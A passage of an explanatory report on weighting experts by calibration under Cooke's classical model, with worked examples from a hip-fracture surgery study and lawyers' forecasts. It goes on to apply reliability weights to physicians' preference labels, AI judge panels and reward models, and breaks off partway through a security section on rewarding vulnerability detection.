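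The three numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert judges uncertainty well, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values will fall into the four bins over many questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula for comparing the expert's results with these percentages:

T = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here M is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true values that fell into bin k, and pₖ is the expected share. An empty bin adds nothing to T. T is 0 when the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least T. This is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

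An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges. If all ten true values fall inside the ranges, five on each side of the median, the score is still 0.55. The information score therefore rewards experts for committing themselves:

information = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

Here rₖ is the share of the scale that bin k covers. On a scale from 0 to 100%, an expert who answers 5, 50 and 95 has spread the probability evenly and scores 0. Answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and answers of 5, 15 and 25 score about 1.2. The organisers average each expert's score over the questions, multiply the average by the expert's calibration score, and rescale the products so that the experts' weights add up to 100%.

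Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions, and the second gives narrower ranges:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True values below the 5th percentile | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5th and the 50th | 4 | 2 |
| Between the 50th and the 95th | 5 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0 | 3 |
| T | 1.50 | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Product | 0.68 | 0.0036 |
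| **Weight** | **99.5%** | **0.5%** |

Expert 2 is badly overconfident, because the ranges they gave should have contained about nine of the ten true values but contained only four. Narrow ranges can't make up for this. Expert 2 would need an information score of about 380 to get the same weight as Expert 1, but the 322 experts in the older studies that Hanea and Nane examined scored between 0.25 and 3.81.

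Organisers usually also set a cut-off and give no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below it. A cut-off of 0.05 would remove Expert 2. To choose it, they try each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, combine the remaining experts' judgments, and score the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. They keep the cut-off that gives the best score. The theoretical reason for a cut-off is that, in the long run, experts then earn the most weight by stating what they believe.

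An expert with no weight can still affect the result, because everyone's answers help set the scale. In a study of ice sheets, removing one such expert from the panel lowered the calibration of the combined answer from 0.7 to 0.3.

Organisers combine the experts' answers by averaging their probability distributions, not their percentiles. Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions keeps substantial probability on both original ranges, so a reader can see that the experts disagree.

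### The hip-fracture test

Bui and colleagues took their 14 seed questions from a Dutch audit of 7,506 patients. In one, participants estimated the percentage of patients aged 90 or older, without dementia and able to walk unaided, who died within 30 days of surgery. The audit lacked the outcome for 19.5% of patients, and the researchers filled the gaps statistically, so the "known" answers are partly estimates.

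Four surgeons and five residents completed the test. Only two of them, both residents, had calibration scores above 0.05. They scored 0.53 and 0.32 and together received 93% of the weight. The other seven, including all four surgeons, shared the remaining 7%, so the researchers apparently used no cut-off. The surgeons typically had 11 years of experience and the residents four, so seniority would have been a poor guide to calibration in this group, although nine people are too few for a general conclusion.

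Weighting lowered the estimated risk for every hypothetical patient:

| Combined estimate of 30-day mortality | Lowest of the 16 patients | Highest of the 16 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weighting | 20.7% | 62.7% |
| Performance weighting | 11.9% | 50.8% |

Two people can move such an estimate substantially under performance weighting. If both residents put a patient's risk at 45% and the other seven participants put it at 75%, equal weighting gives 68%, while performance weighting gives 47%.

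The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. The patient with the highest estimate had severe heart failure, metastatic cancer and kidney failure requiring dialysis. Four published prediction models give maximum risks between 45% and 68%, although none includes severe heart failure or dialysis as a separate factor. Bui and colleagues conclude that the participants probably underestimated the risk for the sickest patients. If so, performance weighting made the estimates worse for the patients most likely to need an alternative to surgery.

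They attribute this to the test's narrow range, which made it too easy. The true answers to the seed questions ranged only from 3.9% to 33.2%, so a good score showed that a participant could judge fairly ordinary risks, but not whether they could judge extreme ones.

The two sets of questions also differed in format. Participants gave three percentiles for each seed question, but for each hypothetical patient they only chose a band, such as 40% to 50%. Hanea and Nane advise using the same format for both, because skill at one kind of estimate may not carry over to another. With bands, Bui and colleagues could also only average single numbers, and a combined risk of 50.8% doesn't show whether the participants roughly agreed or were split between 15% and 95%.

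### The risk of death and the decision to operate

Participants also recommended either surgery or comfort care for each patient. Bui and colleagues weighted the risk estimates by calibration, but not the recommendations. They analysed the recommendations separately, using answers from 14 participants, to find which patient characteristics influenced the choice.

The researchers were right not to apply the same weights to the recommendations. The residents recommended comfort care in 22% of their answers and the surgeons in 54%, and the weights would have let two residents almost decide the question. Those two were better at judging how often patients die, which is weak evidence that they can judge whether an operation is worthwhile for someone with a short time to live.

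The recommendations also reflected more than the risk of death. In an earlier review, dementia multiplied the odds of dying within 30 days by about 1.6. In this study, it multiplied the odds of a recommendation for comfort care by 3.35, though with so few participants the figure could plausibly be from 1.7 to 7.1. Bui and colleagues suggest that participants were also thinking about quality of life, since surgery can speed up mental decline in people with dementia.

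Personal differences between participants accounted for about 30% of the variation in recommendations. Missing information may explain some of this. Seven of the nine participants who commented wanted more clinical detail, such as the state of the patient's lungs or the prognosis for the cancer. Participants also said that in practice they would ask about the wishes of patients and their families.

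### Does weighting beat a plain average?

Organisers rarely learn the true answers to their target questions, so researchers usually test the weights by hiding some of the seed questions. They calculate weights from about 80% of the seed questions and score the combined answers on the rest. With ten seed questions, they average the scores over all 45 ways of choosing which two to hide.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) compared performance weighting with equal weighting in 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weighting did better in 42. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about once in five million times. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found that performance weighting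 did better in 26 of 33 studies.

In each study, the method with the higher product of calibration and information won. Performance weighting won by giving narrower ranges, though its calibration was slightly worse. Its calibration score on the hidden questions averaged 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Both did well, since a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. But multiplying calibration by information sets a particular trade-off between them. Someone planning for a rare disaster might prefer a wide range that contains the truth to a narrow one that misses it slightly more often.

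Other measures also favour performance weighting, but by a smaller margin. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of 75 million predictions of hidden answers, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted median 74% of the time. The 74% figure doesn't measure how much closer it was.

Cooke and colleagues also compared the size of the errors. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as averaging their distributions with equal weights did. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for their uncertainty and averaging their distributions instead of their medians. Weighting experts by their record reduced the remaining error by only about 12%, and this comparison apparently used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

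In one of the studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but combining their distributions gave a median close to 200 with either kind of weighting.

Weighting can help only if some experts are better calibrated than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers to each seed question among each panel's members 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were due to luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But in 20 of the 49 studies, the real experts' average calibration was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would be expected to produce only two or three such studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies, where there would be little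 to gain from weighting.

About three quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. Experts did even worse in a World Health Organization study of foodborne diseases, described in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues, 2016). Only four of the 72 experts in that study scored above 0.05. All 72 took part remotely, and none had done anything similar before.

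The experts who gave the narrowest ranges in that study tended to be the worst calibrated (rank correlation −0.40), so giving the most confident experts the most influence would have been a mistake. Equal weighting produced well-calibrated answers but very wide ranges, with an average information score of about 0.5. Performance weighting raised the score to 1.14 with a modest loss of calibration.

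### Few questions, shared surprises and dominant experts

Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable to performance weighting. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen hid one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weighting did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Another team found a significant advantage at first, but none after adding more studies. Colson and Cooke reply that hiding one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. If an expert did badly on the hidden question, hiding it raises that expert's weight just when the panel has to answer it. The objection is fair, though Cooke has an obvious interest in the result.

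A short test also makes the weights unreliable. If one of the four true values in Expert 1's second bin had fallen into the first bin instead, the calibration score would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.24. With two such changes, it would have been 0.04, below the usual threshold. Luck matters even when experts are perfectly calibrated, because their p-values are then spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. One such expert could score 0.8 and another 0.2, and the first would receive four times the weight purely by chance.

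Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into differences between good scores. In their example, two experts give the same ranges for ten questions, but one also gets four medians exactly right. That expert scores lower, 0.39 against 0.83, because the formula counts a true value equal to the median in the bin below it.

The recommended minimum is 15 seed questions for a panel that has up to 35 target questions, so seed questions could take up nearly a third of the experts' answers. A specialist also has to help write the seed questions and then can't serve on the panel. In a small field, this may exclude one of the few people qualified to answer.

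Adding questions helps less if their answers tend to be correlated. All 14 hip-fracture questions concerned overlapping groups of patients from the same three years. If deaths in those years were unusually high for a reason surgeons couldn't have foreseen, a well-calibrated surgeon would have guessed too low on many questions, and the formula would count these as separate mistakes even though they had the same cause.

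Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, simulated calibration scoring on seed questions with related answers. When the answers were strongly related, up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. Calleo also examined three real studies, on political violence, terrorism and conflict, and oil and economic growth. Each had 18 to 21 seed questions, which provided only as much evidence as 11 to 13 unrelated ones, though the estimate depends on which questions the analyst treats as related.

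The weights also tend to concentrate on very few people. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from every set of 13 questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out.

Researchers disagree about how much harm it does to concentrate the weight on one or two experts. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weighting helped most in studies where it gave one expert all the weight. Its combined score in those studies was about twice that of equal weighting, compared with 1.4 times in the others. In Calleo's simulations, performance weighting did better when more experts kept some influence. When the cut-off was chosen the usual way, one or two experts dominated, and the error on new questions ranged from 6% lower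 than with equal weighting to 1% higher. Without a cut-off, the weight was spread more widely and the error was 16% to 19% lower.

The two analyses used different measures. Calleo's measure combines a penalty for wide ranges with a penalty for missed values that depends on the size of the miss, while the classical model only counts how many true values fall into each bin. Calleo's experts were also simulated, so their mistakes may be more regular than those of real experts. For a small panel with a short test, it still seems safer to drop the cut-off, because a few unlucky questions then can't reduce an expert's weight to zero.

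Calleo also developed calibration scores that account for related questions. These scores were fairer to well-calibrated experts, but the combined answers became no more accurate and sometimes slightly less so. The ordinary score rated every expert too low, but it still gave most of the poorly calibrated experts the lowest scores.

### Letting experts discuss their answers

In the classical model, experts usually answer separately. An expert who has misread a question or doesn't know about a new clinical trial may simply lose weight, when a colleague could have corrected the mistake in a minute. Other forms of structured expert judgment rely more on communication between experts:

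| Method | Contact between experts | How they reach a final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classical model | Often only a joint briefing | Organisers weight experts by their scores on seed questions |
| Delphi | Anonymous; a facilitator passes answers between rounds | Experts revise their answers, often until they converge |
| SHELF (Sheffield Elicitation Framework) | Discussion led by a facilitator | The group agrees on one distribution |
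| IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | Discussion between two rounds of individual answers | Organisers combine the second answers, with or without performance weighting |

The methods treat disagreement differently. In Delphi, experts may converge without becoming more accurate, especially if they see each other's numbers but not the reasons. In SHELF, the group has to agree, and its members can share knowledge and clear up misunderstandings, but a confident speaker may dominate. In IDEA, experts give their second answers privately and don't have to agree, so a minority can keep its view after hearing the arguments against it.

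Hanea, McBride and colleagues tested IDEA in a forecasting tournament for a US intelligence research agency (*The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*). Over four years, 150 participants in groups of about ten estimated the probability of political, economic and military events, such as the release of an imprisoned rebel leader by a certain date. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and what happened.

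Most participants became more accurate after discussion, and those who posted more comments and sources scored better. The study had no group that answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from a second try. More active participants may also have been better forecasters to begin with.

Performance weighting improved the results only slightly in the one year with enough data to test it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers applied it to a group they had already chosen for its good record, which left less to gain. Starting in the third year, they grouped the previous year's best forecasters together without telling them. That group did better than the others each year, but the difference was not significant in the year for which the researchers report a test.

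Critics of performance weighting argue that stable differences between experts are too hard to measure and that organisers should rely on discussion instead. Hanea and colleagues favour combining the two. In the hip-fracture study, discussion might have revealed that participants were picturing different patients from the same description, a problem that calibration scores cannot correct. Weighting the answers they gave after the discussion could then have adjusted for differences in how well they judged the risk.

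### How well lawyers predict their own cases

Lawyers also estimate risks, such as the chance of winning at trial, and the outcomes eventually become known in court. Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010), in *Insightful or Wishful*, asked US lawyers to choose a case due for trial within a year. Each lawyer stated the minimum outcome they would consider a win and the probability of achieving it. After the cases ended, the researchers compared the forecasts of 481 lawyers with the results.

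The lawyers were overconfident on the whole, and those with more years in practice were no better calibrated. Women were slightly better calibrated than men. The researchers asked some lawyers to list reasons they might fail before giving a probability. This has made people more realistic about general-knowledge questions, but it didn't help the lawyers. Elizabeth Loftus, one of the researchers, said in a university press release quoted in ABA Journal's *Lawyers--Especially Men--May Be Too Optimistic About Case Outcomes, Survey Says* that the more confident lawyers were, the more likely they were to fall short.

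An earlier study of Dutch criminal lawyers was more encouraging. The more confident lawyers succeeded more often, and specialists were better calibrated than generalists. Neither result makes confidence a safe basis for weighting, because a lawyer can succeed more often than a colleague and still be overconfident.

The US study also lost many participants. It began with 859 lawyers, and 331 of their cases were postponed until after it ended. If postponed cases tend to turn out differently from the others, the overall figures could understate or overstate the lawyers' performance.

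Lawyers may be overconfident partly because they have to argue for their clients and may come to believe their own arguments. But as Spamann (2024) notes, forecasts about lawyers' own cases can't prove this, because lawyers also choose which side to work for. Someone who already finds injured workers' claims convincing may be more likely to represent injured workers. Experiments that assign people to a side at random can separate the two explanations.

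These results show that lawyers as a group need testing, but not which lawyers deserve more weight. Each lawyer gave only one forecast, and one win or loss is almost no evidence of a person's calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated lawyer would lose one in five of the cases they gave an 80% chance of winning.

To weight lawyers individually, organisers could ask each of them about the same 15 or more pending cases and wait for the rulings. Using cases that none of the lawyers is working on would keep clients' interests from biasing the answers. The cases should come from different courts and areas of law, so that one unexpected ruling doesn't make every lawyer look wrong on several questions at once.

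## Applying reliability weights to preference labels and AI judges

The surgeons in the hip-fracture study estimated percentages, and the organisers could look up the true values for the seed questions. A physician labelling training data usually just picks Answer A or Answer B, and for most pairs nobody knows the right choice. To weight such labels by performance, a developer would have to find some pairs with known answers, ask for probabilities ("90% sure that A is better"), and score them. The developer would also have to limit the weights to questions of fact.

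### Weighting a panel of language models

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried this with language models as the experts. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions by giving a probability for each option. A fifth of the questions in each subject served as seed questions, which set each model's weight for that subject:

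score = average of ln(probability given to the right option)

weight = e^score / sum of e^score over all models

The panel's answer is the option with the highest weighted average probability. Suppose two models each get nine out of ten two-option questions right, but one is always 90% sure and the other 99.9% sure. Their values of e^score are 0.72 and 0.50, so the first gets 59% of the weight. The second gets less weight because it was almost certain of its one wrong answer.

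Zheng and Zhang call this Cooke weighting, but it uses none of the classical model's percentiles, p-values or cut-offs, and it spreads the weight much more evenly.

The tests used a panel of three leading models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4) and a mixed panel with four more models, most of them weaker. MMLU is a broad exam benchmark, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version.

| Accuracy (%) | Leading three, MMLU | Leading three, MMLU-Pro | Mixed seven, MMLU | Mixed seven, MMLU-Pro |
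|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 93.8 | 87.8 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| Majority vote | 94.2 | 87.0 | 92.3 | 84.2 |
| Equal averaging | 93.9 | 86.0 | 92.1 | 83.8 |
| Weighting by log score | 94.0 | 88.0 | 94.3 | 87.8 |

Weighting made almost no difference for the three leading models on MMLU. Their overall scores imply weights between 28% and 37%, close to an equal third. In the mixed panel, weighting scored 2.2 points higher than equal averaging on MMLU and 4.0 points higher on MMLU-Pro. But much of this gain only offset the harm from adding weaker models, and on MMLU-Pro a single model did as well as the weighted panel. A developer using AI judges could therefore use seed questions to pick the best one. That wouldn't work with physicians, since no single physician can label everything.

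Weighting helped most when some members were bad. Zheng and Zhang added five artificial models to the leading three and made the five confidently wrong about economics but reliable on other subjects. Accuracy on economics was 67.4% with equal averaging, 84.7% with one overall weight per model, and 88.9% with a separate weight per model for each subject. The seed questions showed which models were bad even though those models were in the majority.

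Separate weights need enough seed questions in each subject. For the mixed panel on MMLU-Pro, they did slightly worse than one overall weight with five seed questions per subject (85.9% against 86.5%) and slightly better with fifty (87.4% against 86.8%). A developer with few seed questions should probably not split physicians' records by specialty.

Each of these questions has one right option. Zheng and Zhang leave open-ended answers to future work and warn that the weights may not carry over if the seed questions differ from the real ones.

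### Using trusted pairs to weight other labels

*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to reward models, using a small set of trusted preference pairs to weight every other pair in the training data. The method trains a reward model, measures its loss on the trusted pairs, and calculates how that loss would change if each training pair counted slightly more or less. It then adjusts the weights and repeats.

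In one test, researchers trained a reward model on 155,577 preferences from users of Arena, a public site for comparing models. The trusted pairs covered science, maths and coding, with labels from qualified annotators or automatic checks. Without weights, the reward model's loss on new pairs of this kind was 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by always giving even odds. With weights, the loss fell to 0.557.

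The method also made AI labels more useful. Adding 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human ones didn't improve on the human labels alone when every label had equal weight. With learned weights, the mixture did better than either source alone.

Setting reliability weights from a small set of trusted labels might suit fields where experts have little time. Driss and colleagues divided a fixed number of trusted pairs between training and setting the weights, and the best split they tried reserved 250 pairs for the weights. At about five minutes per preference, a lawyer could label 250 pairs in roughly 20 hours. But data that helps predict the trusted labels gets more weight, so a defensible view missing from those labels could lose influence throughout the training data.

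### One good expert against three weaker ones

When experts make independent errors, the best weight for a vote is its log-odds, as Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, explains. If p is the chance that an expert is right:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A physician who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so three such physicians have a combined weight of 1.22. If the first physician prefers Answer A and the other three prefer Answer B, A wins by 0.98, which corresponds to a 73% chance that A is right.

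Suppose the physicians also state their confidence accurately, so the first is 90% sure of A and the others are each 60% sure of B. Different ways of combining their judgments give:

| Method | Support for A |
|---|---|
| Counting votes | 25% |
| Averaging their probabilities equally | 52.5% |
| Averaging with Zheng and Zhang's weights | 56% |
| Log-odds weights | 73% |

Asking for probabilities is enough to reverse the majority's verdict here. But averaging those probabilities equally would let an overconfident physician dominate the result, and seed items guard against that.

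The choice of method changes what the reward model learns. With a 73% chance for A as the training target, the Bradley-Terry formula scores A 0.98 higher than B. With the raw votes as the target, it scores B 1.10 higher than A.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

Most preference data have no seed items, so researchers often estimate reliability from how well annotators agree. The standard method, which Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, typically starts by treating the majority's answers as correct. It then estimates, for each possible correct answer, how often each annotator gives each label. It uses these rates to recalculate the probable answers, giving reliable annotators more influence, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

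Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, used this method to prepare data for DPO, which trains a model directly on preference pairs. They estimated the most probable label for each pair (A, B or a tie) and dropped the ties. Each remaining pair got a weight based on how strongly the reliable annotators agreed:

agreement = 1 − H, where H is the entropy of the weighted vote

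weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(agreement / λ))

H is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. With λ set to 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, and a pair that splits five equally reliable annotators three to two gets 0.51.

They tested the method on 10,461 pairs labelled by 227 annotators, some of them domain experts. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

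| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO on ordinary combined labels | 43.7% |
| DPO without the pairs annotators were least sure about | 45.2% |
| Reliability estimates without pair weights | 45.4% |
| Pair weights without reliability estimates | 42.5% |
| Full method | 46.6% |

The reliability estimates helped more than the pair weights. They raised the share of ties from 12% to 29%, so part of the gain probably came from discarding disputed pairs. Discarding pairs based on the annotators' stated confidence achieved about half the full gain on this test, but only a fifth on another. With a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, the full method lowered the Arena-Hard result from 78.2% to 77.1%.

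A second dataset didn't record who wrote each label, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of labels as if it were one annotator. Most results still improved. They found consistent differences between positions, but the gains are hard to attribute to identifying reliable annotators.

### When the minority is right

Agreement is a poor guide to reliability when several annotators share a mistake. Suppose five physicians label 100 pairs. All five are right on 80, but the other 20 involve a drug interaction that three of them misunderstand in the same way. Li's method estimates each weight as ln((right + 1) / (wrong + 1)), so an annotator with no errors still gets a finite weight.

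| | Three who share the mistake | Two who know the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs they get right | 80% | 100% |
| Agreement with the majority | 100% | 80% |
| Combined weight, based on agreement | 13.8 | 2.7 |
| Combined weight, based on known answers | 4.0 | 9.2 |

A plain vote on the interaction would pick the wrong answer, three to two, and weights based on agreement would make that answer look almost certain. Weights based on known answers would reverse the result, but only if the seed items include the interaction. If the seed items all came from the other 80 pairs, the physicians would get equal weights and the wrong answer would still win.

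In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) gave each expert a trust value in the Bradley-Terry formula and allowed it to be negative, which reverses the expert's labels. Reversing every trust value and the reward together fits the labels equally well, so the labels alone can't determine which version is right. In simulations with three reliable experts and one who tended to prefer the worse option, training found the right reward in all 200 runs. With one reliable expert and three bad ones, it never found the right reward, and it reversed the reliable expert's labels. Dawid and Skene's method has a similar ambiguity, which *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) resolves by choosing the version that agrees with the majority.

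AI judges share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. If the average correlation between the judges' errors is ρ, k judges provide about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

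Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. On one dataset, Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote (72.0%), and weighting judges by their accuracy on questions with known answers reached only 72.2%. On another dataset, Dawid and Skene's method did slightly better than a majority vote. Questions with known answers can help identify a weak judge, but they can't supply a right answer that no judge gave, and all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items.

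Better judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in 91–93% of pairs, but together were worth only 1.4 independent judges. In a panel of ten smaller judges, the majority was wrong on 319 pairs. Removing one group of judges with similar errors gave the right answer on 104 of these, so a correct minority had often been outvoted. But identifying such groups takes about 100 trusted labels, and using those labels to choose a voting rule brought only small gains, and sometimes losses.

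### Would weighting improve physicians' labels?

The HealthBench data can't answer this, because the 2.4% of variance explained by the physician's identity measures leniency, not accuracy.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, shows how to separate the two. For a yes-or-no mark, the model is:

P(physician marks "met") = σ(a × quality − t)

A lenient physician has a low threshold t, and a discerning one has a high a, meaning their marks depend strongly on the answer's quality. Ahn estimates both from ratings alone, and on three benchmarks the method matched human ratings better than a plain average did. But those tests used AI judges that had all rated the same items, whereas most HealthBench cases have marks from only two physicians. The method also cannot detect a mistake that most judges share.

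The rate of disagreement doesn't show how much physicians differ in accuracy either. Two physicians who are each right 87% of the time disagree about as often as a pair with accuracies of 92% and 83%. If each case has one right answer and the physicians make independent errors, the possible gains are:

| Way of settling disputes | Both 87% accurate | One 92%, the other 83% |
|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 87% | 87.5% |
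| Following the more accurate physician | 87% | 92% |
| Asking a third physician, 87% accurate | 95% | 96% |

Reliability weighting adds nothing in the first column and at most 4.5 points in the second. A third opinion does better in both, although its advantage would shrink if physicians tended to make the same mistakes.

On HealthBench, getting a third opinion on disputed cases would also have taken less work than testing the physicians. The 186 physicians disagreed on about 6,600 cases, and settling them would have needed one more mark on each. Testing every physician on 100 seed items would have needed 18,600 marks. The average physician gave only about 330 marks, so the test would have added nearly a third to their labeling work. Testing would make more sense for a small panel whose members each label thousands of answers.

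A shorter test would often give misleading results. On 20 items, a physician who is right 90% of the time should get about 18 right, but one in five physicians with 80% accuracy would also get at least 18. With so few items, a developer can probably estimate only one weight per physician. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) reports that simple reliability weights often capture most of the useful signal from AI judges.

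### Where seed items could come from

Developers could find known answers for preference pairs in several ways:

| Seed item | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Later outcome | A biopsy shows which of two suggested diagnoses was right | Results take time, and a sound decision can still turn out badly |
| Adjudicated case | Several physicians discuss a dispute and settle it | A physician who spots the panel's mistake loses marks |
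| Planted error | An editor changes the dose in a sound answer | The error may be easier to spot than a natural one |

Planted errors are the best way to measure oversight quality, because the developer can choose mistakes that would harm patients. The two answers should have the same style and differ only in the error. Some items should contain no error, since a physician who calls every answer dangerous would otherwise get a perfect score. The developer should mix the items, unmarked, into ordinary work so that physicians don't take extra care with them.

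If a developer pays a third physician to settle disputed cases, the settled cases could improve the training labels and start a record of each physician's reliability. Disputed cases would be harder than typical ones, though, so the developer should also include in that record some cases that nobody disputed.

### Keeping disagreement in the reward

Using any of these weights means assuming that one answer is right. When physicians disagree about how much risk is acceptable, a developer can preserve that disagreement by learning a separate reward for each group of physicians and keeping all the scores.

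Suppose 60% of physicians give Answer A 10 points and the other 40% give it 2, while everyone gives Answer B 6.5. A has the higher average, 6.8. If the developer keeps the groups separate, training can use each answer's lower group score and favour B, which neither group strongly dislikes. Someone still has to decide whether broad acceptability matters more than the average.

Ordinary preference labels may not contain enough information to identify groups of physicians with different preferences. If half the labels favour answer A, the physicians may be split into two firmly opposed groups, or they may all be indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that choices between two answers can't reveal the hidden mix of preferences, and that finding it requires rankings of at least three answers. Developers who want to preserve disagreement should ask for such rankings or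 record which group each physician belongs to.

Another approach is to drop unreliable criteria from the reward. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for rubrics in medicine, law, finance and other fields. During training, an AI judge marks each of 16 answers five times on every criterion. The method then calculates how much of the variation in average marks reflects stable differences between answers, using the formula for the reliability of several examiners' average grade. It keeps a criterion if this share is probably at least one half, which requires a correlation of at least about 0.17 between repeated marks on the same answer. It also keeps criteria when there is too little evidence to decide, and any that the developer has protected.

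The table shows scores for two sizes of Qwen3. Ordinary rubric training also averaged five marks, so the gains come from dropping criteria.

| Test | 4B, ordinary | 4B, RAR² | 30B, ordinary | 30B, RAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 46.2 | 49.7 | 69.7 | 74.3 |
| Law and finance | 39.6 | 43.0 | 47.5 | 52.2 |
| Law and finance, hardest tasks | 18.7 | 20.8 | 38.7 | 41.7 |

In a sample of 100 training cases from each benchmark, the marks that RAR² kept agreed with three human experts more than 95% of the time. The agreement rate for ordinary rubric marks was 11 to 26 percentage points lower.

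However, RAR² measures how consistently the AI judge marks a criterion, not whether experts agree on it. A judge can consistently mark "urges the user to call a doctor today" as met while physicians remain divided over whether an answer should say that. It can also give inconsistent marks on a criterion about a dangerous dose, even if every physician would recognise the danger, and the method might then drop that criterion unless the developer had protected it. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When Yin and colleagues had the judge always choose its most probable output, its marks became more stable but agreed with experts over 15% less.

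A developer could apply the same formula to marks from five physicians instead of five runs of a judge. A low share would identify criteria on which the physicians' marks differ, and the developer could ask why before deciding whether to reword, keep or drop those criteria. Five physicians would have to mark every answer, so this would be practical only for a sample of answers.

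## Security: rewards from checkable facts and from analysts' judgment

Security experts publish much of their judgment in the course of ordinary work. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used program, a public CVE record usually describes it, and the program's developers publish the code that fixes it. Analysts also rate how severe flaws are and label the methods attackers use. A developer can train a model to match these records without asking experts for anything new, but the records cover only part of each task:

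| Defensive task | What a program or AI judge can check | What an analyst has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in code | Whether an answer identifies a flaw already on record | Whether an unrecorded flaw is real |
| Reading threat reports | Whether an answer gives the right label from a standard catalogue | Whether the evidence supports the label, and how to respond |
| Ranking severity | Whether the score follows from the ratings | The ratings themselves, and what to fix first |

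### Turning vulnerability records into a reward

In *VULPO*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to find flaws in C and C++ code. Their 19,700 examples came in pairs, one with a known flaw and the other the same code after the fix. Each example also included related code, because some flaws can't be seen without it. In one case, a function uses a helper's result without checking that there is one, and only the helper's code shows that it can return nothing when memory runs out.

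The researchers decided against training a reward model because there was too little good annotated reasoning about vulnerabilities. They used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as an AI judge instead, and gave it a checklist based on the CVE description, the developers' note about the fix and the lines of code that changed. The reward is:

reward = 0.4 × verdict + 0.2 × location + 0.4 × reasoning

For flawed code, the verdict scores 1 if the answer identifies the recorded flaw and −1 if it doesn't. For fixed code, it scores −1 if the answer claims the flaw is still there and 1 otherwise. Location and reasoning each score 0, 0.5 or 1, but count only when the verdict is right. An answer in the wrong format loses 0.2.

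One flaw in the data is in code that controls a keyboard's backlight. The code schedules a brightness change for later, but someone may unplug the keyboard first. The program then uses memory it has already released, an error called "use after free". Four hypothetical answers would score as follows:

| Answer | Verdict | Location | Reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code is safe because it uses a lock | −1 | – | – | −0.4 |
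| Use after free, but in the wrong place and for the wrong reason | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
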